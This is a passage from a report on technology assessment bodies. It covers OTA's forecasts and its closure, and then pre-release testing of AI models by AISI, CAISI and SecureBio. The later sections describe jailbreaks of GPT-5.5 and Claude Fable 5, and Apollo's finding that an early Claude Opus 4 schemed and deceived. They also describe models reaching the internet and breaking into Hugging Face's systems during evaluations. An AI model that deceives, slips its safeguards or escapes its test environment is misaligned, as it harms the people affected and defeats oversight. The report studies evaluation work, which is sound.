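In 1982 OTA also forecast the average fuel economy of new cars, in miles per gallon. Its estimates varied with how fast technology improved and how many buyers switched to small cars. The table gives the lowest and highest estimates.

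| Year | OTA's full range | Outcome | Error | Inside OTA's range? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 30–37 | 27.6 | +9% | No |
| 1990 | 36–53 | 28.0 | +29% | No |
| 1995 | 39–65 | 28.6 | +36% | No |
| 2000 | 43–78 | 28.5 | +51% | No |

The outcome for 1985 fell below the forecast range, even though that year was close enough for manufacturers to have settled their plans. The later forecasts depended on strong and steady demand for economical cars, but by the mid-1990s the real price of petrol had fallen 40 per cent from its 1981 peak, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Advanced Automotive Technology* (1995). Engines became more efficient, but carmakers used much of the improvement to sell heavier and faster cars. A forecast that fuel economy would stay at the 1981 average of 25 miles per gallon would have been only 12 per cent too low in 2000.

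The Office of Technology Assessment understood that people might not buy the most economical cars engineers could build. It calculated that new cars in 1981 could have averaged 33 miles per gallon if every buyer had chosen the most economical car in each size class. But its forecasts assumed that demand for fuel economy would remain strong.

OTA did better in 1995, when it expected the average new car to become about 25 per cent more economical by 2015 if petrol rose gradually to $1.50 a gallon, in 1994 dollars. The actual improvement was about 30 per cent, from 28.6 to about 37 miles per gallon. OTA's forecast of fuel economy in 2015, which it gave without a range, was therefore about 4 per cent too low. The price of petrol in 2015 was also close to OTA's assumption after allowing for inflation, though it had been much higher for several years before that. OTA had wrongly assumed there would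 be no new regulations; the government tightened fuel economy standards for cars from 2011.

OTA was also right that technology could bring much larger gains. It thought that by 2005 carmakers could probably introduce mid-size cars capable of 39 to 61 miles per gallon. In 2003 Toyota began selling a mid-size version of the Prius, a petrol-electric hybrid, with an official American rating of 55 miles per gallon. OTA had described Japanese carmakers as "particularly skeptical about hybrids" in September 1995, a month before Toyota showed the first Prius at the Tokyo Motor Show.

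OTA's cautious forecast of how quickly advanced vehicles would spread may still have been too optimistic. It thought they might fill the new-car market by 2020 or 2025 unless a crisis intervened. In 2024, hybrid and electric vehicles together made up only about a fifth of new cars and light trucks sold in the United States.

### Are there European forecasts to check?

European assessors made far fewer forecasts that can be checked, because lay panels mostly made recommendations and Britain's office mostly wrote neutral briefings. Even in its 2002 report on online shopping, TAB mainly judged that new policy was not yet urgent. Online sales later grew to about an eighth of German retail trade, but that does not contradict TAB's judgement.

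France's timetable for nuclear waste comes closer to a forecast, but its dates were legal targets, so the delays do not count as errors in OPECST's forecasting. A 2006 law set goals of opening a deep repository in 2025, subject to permission, and running a prototype transmutation plant by the end of 2020. Neither happened, and the government abandoned its planned prototype reactor in 2019. This report has not scored any forecasts from European offices.

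### How well do other technology forecasters do?

Research on technology forecasts in general gives mixed results. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) examined 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had described in 1967 as very likely by the end of the century. Judges decided that fewer than half had arrived on time. About 80 per cent of the forecasts about computers and communications were right, a much higher share than in other fields.

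In *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) examined 1990s forecasts of the weapons and equipment of 2020, including unmanned systems, guns and missiles. They found the forecasts quite accurate overall by several measures, though accuracy differed greatly between information technologies and those meant to have physical effects.

These studies mostly cover forecasts of whether a device will exist by a certain date, which is easier to predict than how many people will use it. For example, the milk hormone worked and reached the market before 2000, so it could count as a success on a list of inventions, but OTA's forecast of milk production was 36 per cent too high. Forecasts of use matter more to a legislature, because pollution, imports and jobs depend on how widely people adopt a technology.

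OTA's four reports can't be used to estimate a hit rate comparable with those in these studies. They are not a random sample of its roughly 750 publications, and they are not independent of one another, since the same view of oil prices shaped both the 1980 and 1982 forecasts. Even if they were a random sample and two of the four were accurate, the true share for all 750 could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 93 per cent. To estimate that share to within ten percentage points, a researcher would need to score about 85 publications chosen at random, and many of those might contain no forecasts to score.

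### Were these forecasts only scenarios?

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) could reply that it was describing what might happen under certain conditions rather than making predictions. It made roughly this argument in advance in 1995, when it told readers to treat its pessimistic estimates mainly as "signposts of where attention must be directed" and its optimistic ones as signs of strong potential.

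Judging a forecast by its conditions is fair if the forecaster names a condition that anyone can check. In 1982 OTA said that if the government withdrew its financial support for synthetic fuels, production from coal and shale was unlikely to reach even the low estimate for 1990, and perhaps for 2000, unless oil prices rose much faster than expected. In 1986 Congress closed the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, which provided that support. Oil prices fell, and the industry hardly developed. The conditional forecast was right, although the headline range for 2000 was far too high.

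The same defence does not work for the import forecast. OTA said that if the government ended its conservation and synthetic fuel policies, imports in a healthy economy could reach 5 to 6 million barrels a day by 2000. The government dropped the synthetic fuel programme but kept fuel economy standards, and the economy was healthy. By OTA's reasoning, imports should have been no higher than 6 million barrels a day, but they were 10.4 million.

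The car forecasts are harder to judge. OTA said its estimates depended on favourable market conditions, which did not last. It also wrote that with weaker demand new cars might average "40 mpg or less" in 2000, which covers the actual average of 28.5. But its estimates ranged from 43 to 78 mpg, so with that caveat almost no result could prove OTA wrong. OTA also stated, without any condition, that increases in fuel efficiency "will continue", but the average for new cars rose by less than one mile per gallon between 1985 and 2000.

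It is fair to score OTA's projection of farm numbers as a prediction, even though OTA introduced it with the words "if present trends continue". Congress wanted to know whether those trends would continue. Five committees had asked OTA to project the "most likely picture" of farming in 2000, according to an interim version of the report, the Office of Technology Assessment's *Technology, Public Policy, and the Changing Structure of American Agriculture* (1985). The full report used the same phrase for its projection of farm numbers.

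When a forecast's stated condition is not met, the forecast should count as untested. It may still have been useful. In 1995, for example, OTA estimated that petrol at $3 a gallon would raise the average fuel economy of new cars to 39 miles per gallon by 2015, and a legislator could use that estimate when considering a fuel tax. But a legislator also needs to know how likely each set of conditions is. That likelihood is the most important part of the forecast, and readers have to estimate it themselves if the office will not.

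### Can a warning prove itself wrong?

A warning may also fail to come true because people acted on it. In the 1970s chemists warned that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators would damage the ozone layer. In 1987 governments signed a treaty that cited the danger and limited the gases, and they later phased most of them out. Factories made less of the gases, scientists then measured falling levels of chlorine in the atmosphere, and the worst forecasts of ozone loss did not come true. Because every step is on record, the chemists can fairly argue that those forecasts failed because people acted on the warning.

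The idea that a forecast failed because people heeded it is much less convincing for the oil forecasts of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). In a 1980 memorandum, OTA warned that the United States would probably face "intense competition" for imported oil before the end of the century. Americans did use less oil in the next few years, but the price had more than doubled since 1978, which gave them a strong reason to save whether or not Congress read the memorandum. The country also didn't follow the advice for long, and by 2000 it was importing far more oil than in 1980.

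OTA sent interim findings from its farm report to the committees that were writing the 1985 farm bill, so its warning could have affected the outcome. OTA was particularly worried about moderate-size farms, with sales of $100,000 to $199,000 a year. If Congress had heeded the warning, those farms should have been the ones that survived. But the number of farms held up largely because so many very small ones remained, which suggests that the warning was not the reason.

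Donella Meadows, an environmental scientist on the report's advisory panel, criticised it in a newspaper column (Meadows 1986). She quoted a Kansas farmer who called a large hog complex, built by a lawyer, a banker and a feed company, "a tax write-off". If tax breaks encouraged farms like that one, a change in the law could have slowed the trend that OTA projected. Congress restricted tax shelters in 1986, which may have had some effect on large farms. But the reform covered the whole economy and had no obvious connection with OTA's report.

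An office may defend a failed forecast by saying that people heeded its warning. That is a claim of influence and has to pass the same four checks as any other. Otherwise, the office could claim success whether or not the disaster happened. OTA's claims of influence have rarely passed all four checks, so it can seldom use this defence.

Some warnings are never tested. OTA warned in 1988 that the software for the proposed missile defence system might fail catastrophically in its first battle, but the United States never built the system.

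## Why were some of these bodies closed, and did their influence play a part?

OTA's three reports on missile defence had no clear effect on the budget of the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), but some of OTA's admirers think they led Congress to stop funding OTA. Congress closed the office in 1995, seven years after the last of the reports. If it did so as a punishment, an assessor that gets in the way of a powerful programme risks being closed.

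### How Congress closed OTA

Republicans won both houses of Congress in November 1994 after promising to cut government spending, starting with Congress's own. By March 1995, Senator Connie Mack of Florida, who chaired the subcommittee on Congress's budget, intended to end OTA's funding, according to AIP's *On the Edge* (1995).

OTA came close to surviving. On 21 June, Vic Fazio, a California Democrat, proposed restoring its funding. Amo Houghton, a New York Republican, proposed keeping a smaller OTA inside the Congressional Research Service for $15 million a year. The House preferred Houghton's version by 228 votes to 201, but then rejected the amended proposal by 214 to 213. AIP reported that Democrats accused the Republican leaders of ignoring two members who were trying to vote. The Congressional Record (1995) shows that the House voted again the next day. This time it backed the plan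 by 220 to 204, according to AIP's *Senate Votes to Terminate OTA; Action Shifts to Conference Committee* (1995).

The Senate's Appropriations Committee objected that merging OTA with the Congressional Research Service would "substantially harm" the latter, because the two agencies worked so differently. On 20 July senators voted 54 to 45 to set aside a proposal by Ernest Hollings, a South Carolina Democrat, to save OTA. COSSA's *House, Senate Agree to Kill Technology Office* (1995) reported that the House gave way in the final negotiations. Congress provided $6.1 million for an orderly shutdown, and OTA closed on 29 September.

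These votes crossed party lines. Republicans held 54 seats in the Senate, but two of them, Orrin Hatch and Ted Stevens, sponsored the effort to save OTA, so some Democrats must have voted to close it. In the House, Democrats held just over 200 seats, so the 220 votes for Houghton's plan included some Republicans.

### Was it revenge for Star Wars?

After OTA's first SDI report, Hatch asked the Senate Ethics Committee to review the agency. In 1988 Senator Jesse Helms called its work on SDI "both pernicious and distorted". Graves and Kosar (2018) argue in *Bring in the Nerds* that this work helped cause OTA's closure. John Gibbons, OTA's director throughout the dispute, warned in 2005 that a revived OTA would not be safe "if its studies repeatedly prove inconvenient to vested political interests".

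But conservatives had attacked OTA before Reagan announced SDI. In 1980 the journalist Donald Lambro called its studies duplicative, shoddy and "not altogether objective". Soon afterwards Republican Senator Mack Mattingly tried to end its funding, but others in his party stopped him. OTA's budget then grew from about $15.6 million in the 1985 fiscal year to more than $21 million in 1995. Adjusted for inflation, it peaked in 1992, four years after the last SDI report, according to the Congressional Research Service. This growth is only weak evidence that the SDI reports didn't lead to OTA's closure, because Democrats controlled the House throughout and OTA's opponents may have had to wait for a Republican majority.

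Hatch's behaviour is better evidence, because he was among the angriest senators in 1984 but testified for OTA in 1995 and tried to save it. Peter Blair, who worked at OTA during the dispute, told Statecraft that the SDI reports were not the most significant factor. He thinks Gibbons's warning applies better to today's more partisan Congress than to the Congress of 1995.

Newt Gingrich, the new Speaker of the House, called OTA "a staff-driven bureaucracy made up largely of liberal Democrats" that often gave bad advice, and said members could consult scientists directly. Blair answers that Congress already had plenty of scientific advice and needed someone independent to check it, much as a house buyer needs an inspector.

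The charge of bias is hard to test. Committee chairs requested most of OTA's studies, and the House chairs were always Democrats, so its choice of subjects would have reflected Democratic interests even if its analysis was fair. Gibbons also left OTA in 1993 to become President Clinton's science adviser, which probably made the charge easier to believe.

### A small saving and few friends

OTA cost $22 million a year, less than 1 per cent of the $2.4 billion legislative budget. Closing it supplied about a ninth of the $200 million that Senate leaders wanted to save in the first year. Blair thinks the attraction was symbolic, because Republicans could say they had abolished an entire agency. AIP reported that the Senate's budget plan also recommended cutting the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditors, by 25 per cent, which would have saved far more money without abolishing an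 agency.

In 1995 Congress also ended funding for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a small body that advised federal agencies on their procedures. It had not been involved in any dispute over missiles, which suggests that a body could lose its funding that year just for being small and dispensable.

OTA was easy to close because ordinary members of Congress could not commission its studies, and its supporters were mostly senior committee members. After the election, the Democratic chairs lost their posts and about a third of the members were new. Blair recalls that the newcomers did not know what OTA was or think it important. The House never formally appointed its members to OTA's governing board that year.

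Slow reports had not helped OTA win support. Robert Walker, a Republican who had chaired the House Science Committee, complained in 2001 that they often came "well after the decisions had been made". Blair, who later worked at the National Academies for 20 years, accepts that this was a problem. But he says the Academies, which Congress kept using, may have been even slower.

The official reason for closing OTA was that it duplicated other agencies' work. Ron Packard, who managed the bill in the House, said that the Congressional Research Service and GAO "can do the same thing as OTA", although he also praised OTA's staff. Kunkle points out that opponents had raised the same objection when Congress was creating the office.

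The best explanation for OTA's closure in 1995 is that Congress wanted to cut its own spending and chose an agency with narrow support. The SDI reports probably made the choice more agreeable to some Republicans, but there is little evidence that they decided it.

### Did other agencies take over the work?

*After the Fall* (Blair, 2013) reports that the Congressional Research Service never took over OTA's work and that an expected increase in Congress's use of the National Academies did not last. If OTA had only duplicated the work of other agencies, they should have been able to replace it fairly easily.

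GAO, which became the Government Accountability Office in 2004, took up some of OTA's work. In 2001 Congress told GAO to spend up to $500,000 on a trial assessment, which produced a 2002 report on using fingerprints and other physical traits to identify people at the border. By April 2020, about 18 years later, GAO had published 16 technology assessments, with none between April 2005 and July 2010. Warner found that OTA had completed a similar number, 15 to 20 full reports, each year in the early 1980s.

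This is strong evidence that other agencies were not doing what OTA did. It is weaker evidence that Congress missed OTA's work, since Congress could have paid GAO to do more of it.

In 2019 GAO set up a larger science and technology team at Congress's direction. The team planned to grow from 49 staff to 70 that year and eventually to as many as 140, though these staff also audit federal science programmes. It passed 100 in the early 2020s and has since published assessments of generative AI. Blair's main criticism is that GAO has no governing board like OTA's to set priorities, and that auditing dominates the agency. In 2025 a House committee proposed cutting GAO's whole budget by about half, but Congress kept it roughly level for the 2026 fiscal year.

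Congress never repealed the law that created OTA, so it could reopen the office just by funding it. The table shows the main attempts to do that or to create a similar office.

| Year | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Bill for $20 million a year | No vote |
| 2004 | $30 million for an assessment centre at GAO | House rejected it |
| 2007 | Bill for $25 million a year | No vote |
| 2011 and 2014 | $2.5 million | House rejected both |
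| 2016 | $2.5 million | Lost by 179 to 223 |
| 2017 | $2.5 million | Lost by 45 votes |
| 2018 | Money moved from a buildings account | House rejected it |
| 2019 | $6 million | House agreed, but the final law left it out |

Money is unlikely to have been the main obstacle to reviving OTA, because the request was only $2.5 million. Graves and Kosar found that most Democrats voted for revival and most Republicans against, although the Republican chairmen of the House committees on science and homeland security supported it in 2017. For Republicans, reopening OTA would also have meant undoing a party victory. SpaceRef reported that Jack Kingston, who chaired the House subcommittee on Congress's budget, opposed one attempt, saying that Congress had closed OTA "on a bipartisan level" and had expected to get technology studies elsewhere.

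In 2019 the National Academy of Public Administration reviewed Congress's scientific advice but did not evaluate whether to revive OTA, partly because Congress had chosen not to revive it for 25 years. That year Mark Takano, a Democrat, and Thom Tillis, a Republican, introduced nearly identical bills that would have let any member request a study. This would have addressed OTA's biggest political weakness, but neither bill became law. In April 2026, CSRL, a research group that Ralph Nader founded, still described OTA as a former congressional office (CSRL 2026).

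### Denmark spends the money on research

The Danish Board of Technology lost its legal status with much less argument. On 15 November 2011 every party in the Danish parliament signed a deal to raise a reserve fund for research by 300 million kroner, to 986 million. They agreed to pay for part of the increase by ending the board's annual grant, which was 10.5 million kroner in 2011. Folketinget's *Forslag til Lov om ophævelse af lov om Teknologirådet* (2012), the bill that abolished the board, put the saving at about 10 million kroner a year, or roughly 3 per cent of the increase.

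The research minister, Morten Østergaard, denied that the decision was a criticism of the board's work. In Ministeriet for Forskning, Innovation og Videregående Uddannelser's *Svar på L 79* (2012), a written answer to a parliamentary committee, he called it a necessary change of priorities. The money did go where he said it would, which gives his explanation some support.

The board itself proposed becoming a foundation, which it did on 20 June 2012. Østergaard refused to give the new foundation a fixed grant, since that would have defeated the purpose of the saving. The foundation had to compete for paid work, and parliament could hire it like any other customer.

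In its entry in EPTA's guide, the board attributed its closure to Danish politics having split into two hostile blocs over the previous ten years. It said the parties therefore had less use for independent assessments and had been asking for far fewer parliamentary hearings. The board was also poorly placed to defend itself, because its grant came from the research ministry's budget, where it competed with research, and the law barred members of parliament from sitting on its governing board.

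Three days after the deal, the heads of Europe's other technology assessment offices sent the Danish parliament an open letter of protest. The board's reputation abroad was much stronger than its support at home. Its influence seems to have had little to do with the closure, because its best claim to have changed a deployment decision went back to a 1989 conference on mapping human genes.

### Why did other offices last?

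Two other European closures look similar. The German state of Baden-Württemberg set up a technology assessment academy in Stuttgart in the early 1990s and closed it at the end of 2003 to save money. The Flemish parliament in Belgium founded an institute in 2000 and closed it at the end of 2012, apparently for the same reason. Neither body is known to have changed a deployment decision, so the closures don't look like punishment for influence.

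The offices in France, the Netherlands, Britain, Germany, Switzerland and the European Parliament have all lasted 35 years or more. Being less intrusive does not explain why all of them survived. Britain's office produces neutral briefings, but members of France's office write bills and study nuclear power. OTA avoided recommendations, and Congress still closed it.

Low cost does not explain survival either. The Danish board's grant was only about €1.3 million a year, while the Rathenau Institute in the Netherlands has survived with a budget several times larger. OTA cost much more than any of the European offices, but very little by the standards of Congress.

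Ties to parliament seem to matter more for survival, though having politicians on the governing board is not enough. Members of Congress held every voting seat on OTA's board, and members of the Flemish parliament held half the seats on their institute's board, yet both bodies were closed. It probably helps more if many politicians use the office. In Germany, all the party groups can propose studies and must agree on the final list, so each would lose something if the office closed. The British office writes for every member of both houses. The Dutch and Swiss bodies are exceptions, since they are outside parliament and have still lasted.

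### Are effective assessors punished?

If legislatures punish assessment bodies for being effective, the bodies that change more deployment decisions should close sooner. The table gives each body's age when it closed, or in 2026 if it is still open, and the number of claims of influence rated at least "plausible". TAB's age is counted from 1990, when it started work.

| Body | Age in years | Claims at least "plausible" | Outcome |
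|---|---|---|---|
| US National Center for Health Care Technology | 3 | 1 of 1 | Closed 1981 |
| OTA | 23 | 3 of 8 | Closed 1995 |
| Danish Board of Technology | 26 | 1 of 4 | Lost legal status 2012 |
| England: NICE | 27 | 1 of 1 | Open |
| Switzerland: TA-SWISS | 35 | 1 of 3 | Open |
| Germany: TAB | 36 | 2 of 3 | Open |
| Britain: POST | 37 | 0 of 1 | Open |
| European Parliament: STOA | 39 | 1 of 1 | Open |
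| Netherlands: Rathenau Institute | 40 | 1 of 2 | Open |
| France: OPECST | 43 | 3 of 4 | Open |

The table offers evidence both for and against the idea that bodies were closed because of their influence. The closed bodies succeeded in 5 of 13 claims and the survivors in 9 of 15, which counts against the idea. But the closed bodies had about one success for every ten years of operation, and the survivors about one for every 29, which is what the idea predicts. Neither comparison deserves much weight, because OTA published far more than the others and NICE's single entry stands for about 70 appraisals a year, nearly all of which decide what the health service funds.

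The National Center for Health Care Technology is the only good example of a body closed because of its influence. Its advice affected what Medicare paid for, and doctors and device makers lobbied against it. OTA is a much weaker example. Its best claims to influence concern lie detectors and a pneumonia vaccine, and in both cases Congress had voted for the result. The reports that made OTA most unpopular were on SDI, where its effect on deployment is "not shown", which suggests that an assessment body can make powerful enemies without changing what gets built.

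NICE has had more effect on deployment than any other body in the table, and it has refused treatments that patients and drug companies badly wanted. Ministers have overridden some of its refusals and raised its price threshold, but they have not closed it. Without it, the health service would still have to refuse some treatments, and ministers would take the blame themselves.

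## Have AI evaluators changed what was released?

The British and American bodies that test AI models before release cannot bind anyone the way NICE binds the health service. Companies volunteer for testing and then decide what to release. Outside testers have still got companies to fix faults in their products. In June 2026, Anthropic also withdrew two models for nearly three weeks after Amazon researchers found a way round the safeguards on one of them.

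Pre-deployment evaluation means testing a model's capabilities and safeguards before its release. The safeguards are usually of two kinds. Developers train the model to refuse dangerous requests, and they add classifiers, which are separate programs that monitor conversations and block the dangerous ones.

### Who tests AI models, and what can they do?

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the science department, depends on companies' goodwill, as two reports from September 2026 show. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that the White House wanted American officials to see new OpenAI and Anthropic models before AISI did. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. AISI was testing an unreleased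 OpenAI model by 10 November, so it had not lost OpenAI's cooperation for good.

The American body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. By May 2026 it had voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and had completed more than 40 assessments, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that ruled out compulsory licensing and asked officials to design a voluntary testing framework. Under the framework, companies could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners got them, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*.

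Fortune (2026) reported in August that only a select group of companies would know the framework's details, and the White House had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. By November CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its staff were reporting informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about its independence, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The American cases below all predate the renaming.

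The European Union has the strongest formal powers. Its AI Act of 2024 requires developers to test their most capable models for serious risks. Under the Act's timetable, from 2 August 2026 the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, can demand access to a model and appoint outside experts to evaluate it. It can also tell a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine the company if it refuses. But companies do not need the Commission's approval to release a model, and none of the cases below involved these powers.

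| Body | Legal basis | How it gets access | May it publish? | May it delay or forbid a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain: AISI | Part of a government department | Companies agree | Yes, and it often does | No |
| United States: CAISI | Part of the Commerce Department; executive order of June 2026 | Voluntary agreements | Yes, within confidentiality terms | No, though its parent department can restrict exports |
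| European Union: AI Office | AI Act, 2024 | It can demand access | Yes, but it must protect trade secrets | It cannot require approval first; the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
| Private testers | Contract with the developer | Companies invite them | Depends on the contract | No |

Private testers do much of the AI evaluation, but American law does not generally require companies to use them. A 2025 California law requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in their risk assessments, but it does not require them to use any.

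### From access to report

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in autumn 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the dates of each stage, which testers often leave out.

On 26 October, OpenAI gave SecureBio access to several versions of the same model: some with the safeguards that the public would get, one with the biological classifiers switched off, and one with no biological safeguards. Testers need the protected versions to find out whether the safeguards work, and the unprotected version to measure the model's knowledge, which they can't do if it refuses every question.

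SecureBio asked GPT-6.2 Astra difficult questions about laboratory biology and compared its answers with those of experts. On a virology test, the model scored about 61 per cent and the experts scored 21.6 per cent. SecureBio also gave the model longer tasks, such as reproducing published biological software, and counted how often it refused hazardous requests. Virologists also questioned it by hand. OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance from the model, but SecureBio chose the methods. SecureBio concluded that the model was highly capable, though not a distinct step beyond earlier models.

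SecureBio sent preliminary findings on 30 October, received updated versions on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model four days later, and SecureBio's summary became public on 2 December. The whole evaluation took 18 days. Working that fast avoids OTA's problem of reporting after the decision but leaves very little time to investigate anything unexpected.

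Testing without safeguards carries its own risk. OpenAI has disclosed that its models reached the public internet while outside organizations were testing their hacking ability, in ways that called for incident reports. AISI's testers had deliberately turned on internet access to imitate the conditions of a real attack, while the security company Irregular had meant to keep its tests isolated.

### Faults that companies fixed

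A repair to a safeguard counts as a deployment decision here because it restricts what people can do with the product. A developer's statement crediting the tester is good evidence that the tester influenced the repair.

Two of the clearest cases date from 2025. In September, OpenAI wrote that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates websites and software for its users, and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day. The same month, Anthropic wrote that British and American government testers had found weaknesses that led it to restructure some of its safeguards. Both companies had tested their own products and missed these flaws. Someone else would probably have found them eventually, but it might have been an attacker. Both claims are "well supported", although the companies had some interest in looking cooperative.

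In the spring of 2025, Apollo Research, a group that studies deception by AI systems, tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised Anthropic not to release it because it schemed and deceived too readily. Anthropic published this advice when it launched a later version in May. It attributed most of the behaviour to the early version's willingness to follow harmful instructions, which it then corrected. Developers normally keep improving a model until launch, so Anthropic may never have intended to release the version that Apollo tested. The claim that Apollo changed what Anthropic released is therefore only "plausible".

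In 2026 AISI found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a way to bypass the model's safeguards that worked on every malicious hacking request in the test. It took six hours to develop. OpenAI updated the safeguards several times afterwards, The Decoder reported, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking whether the final version worked. The claim that AISI got OpenAI to strengthen the safeguards is "plausible".

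In one test for its preliminary findings on GPT-6.2 Astra, SecureBio measured whether the model would help someone get round the security checks on synthetic DNA orders. Earlier OpenAI models had refused every such request even with the classifiers off, but this one refused only 2.1 per cent. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused them all.

The versions with full public safeguards had refused every request throughout, so ordinary users would not have noticed a difference. The repair would matter if somebody got past the classifiers or OpenAI switched them off for a trusted customer. SecureBio is the only source for the sequence of events, but it gives dates and percentages that OpenAI could easily dispute if they were wrong. OpenAI might also have noticed the problem itself before launch, since the model's behaviour had changed so much. This claim is also "plausible".

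### The withdrawal of Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work. Before the launch, the American government, AISI, private testers and Anthropic's staff had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

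Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower jailbreak. They used it to get Fable to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June, three days after the launch, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality straight away, so it suspended both models for everyone.

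Anthropic thought the order was disproportionate. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model Anthropic tried, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic argued that no developer could release anything if a single narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model. It said it still wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

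The government did not publish the June order or the reasons for it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identified the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely legal basis. That Act lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs an export licence. The department had often used this power for shipments of chips to China, but never so broadly.

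On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 per cent of the time, but also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extremely strong.

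The claim that Amazon's report caused the withdrawal is rated "plausible". The government had helped to test Fable and allowed its launch, so something probably changed its mind in those three days, and the report is the obvious candidate. But the order is secret, and the letter to Anthropic gave no details. Just Security mentions another theory, that the government was singling out Anthropic, which the Department of War had designated a supply chain risk in February. If the government published the order and it cited the report, the rating would rise to "well supported".

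The new classifier is a clearer case. Anthropic wrote that it built the classifier to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. Without the report and the ban, Anthropic would hardly have accepted more false alarms to block behaviour it considered routine defensive work. The claim that an outside finding changed Fable's safeguards is "well supported".

CAISI's part in ending the ban is "not shown". Its tests came before the government lifted the controls, and it belongs to the department that had imposed them. But when the government partly restored Mythos 5, Fortune (2026) reported that it was unclear what officials had required of Anthropic, and Anthropic's later account does not link the decision to CAISI's results.

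### OpenAI waits for the government

Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. Axios's *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. The request became public on 25 June, while Anthropic's models were still under export controls. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the company would cooperate, although this was not its preferred way to release models.

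About 20 partners got the model while CAISI tested it, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI made the model generally available on 9 July. Quartz (2026) reported that Altman called the process a "collaborative back and forth" in which officials raised concerns for OpenAI to resolve.

A White House official denied that the government had approved anything, telling Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases rested entirely with the companies. That accurately described the executive order, but the Commerce Department had just forced a competitor's models off the market, so OpenAI had good reason to treat the request as more than advice.

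It is "plausible" that government testing delayed GPT-5.6's general release by about two weeks. The timing fits, and Altman's memo suggests OpenAI would have preferred to release the model widely at once. But White House officials, not CAISI, made the request, and they might have wanted to restrict such a capable model even without anyone to test it. In that case, the testing may have shortened the delay by giving officials a reason to end it. Waiting for an assessment may also have delayed modified crops in France, before the lay panel met.

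There is less evidence that CAISI's findings changed the model. Altman did not say what concerns officials had raised or what OpenAI did about them, so that claim is "not shown".

### What the companies' own rules required

Companies also restrict models because of their own policies, and it is easy to give outside testers the credit for those restrictions. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts dangerous capabilities into levels. A model reaches the "Critical" level for hacking if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from only a general goal. OpenAI wrote these definitions, applies them to its own models and decides whether the safeguards are good enough for release.

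On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for a forthcoming model, which became GPT-6 Astra. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes this judgement to the company's latest internal evaluations and to expert assessments. OpenAI paused internal work that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and promised to involve government agencies in testing.

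On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level, the first of its models to do so. The company wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks to strengthen its protections. It trained Astra to refuse more hacking requests, so that the model resisted 91.5 per cent of attempted jailbreaks in one set of tests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest version of GPT-5.6. It added monitoring that could stop the model from taking unauthorised actions. It also let only a small group of testers use Astra for advanced security work at first, and planned to give more defenders access later.

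The Critical rating did not stop the release. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) reported the launch on 3 September. A limited set of organisations got the model that day, and OpenAI said paying ChatGPT users would have it within days.

The claim that outside evaluators caused these delays and restrictions is "not shown". OpenAI had already announced stricter controls when it promised to bring in government testers. Some of the delay came from a two-week pause in some training, which OpenAI used to secure its own systems after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems during an earlier evaluation. At least one outside tester was also less alarmed than OpenAI. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that it could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, the kind that OpenAI's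 Critical threshold is about.

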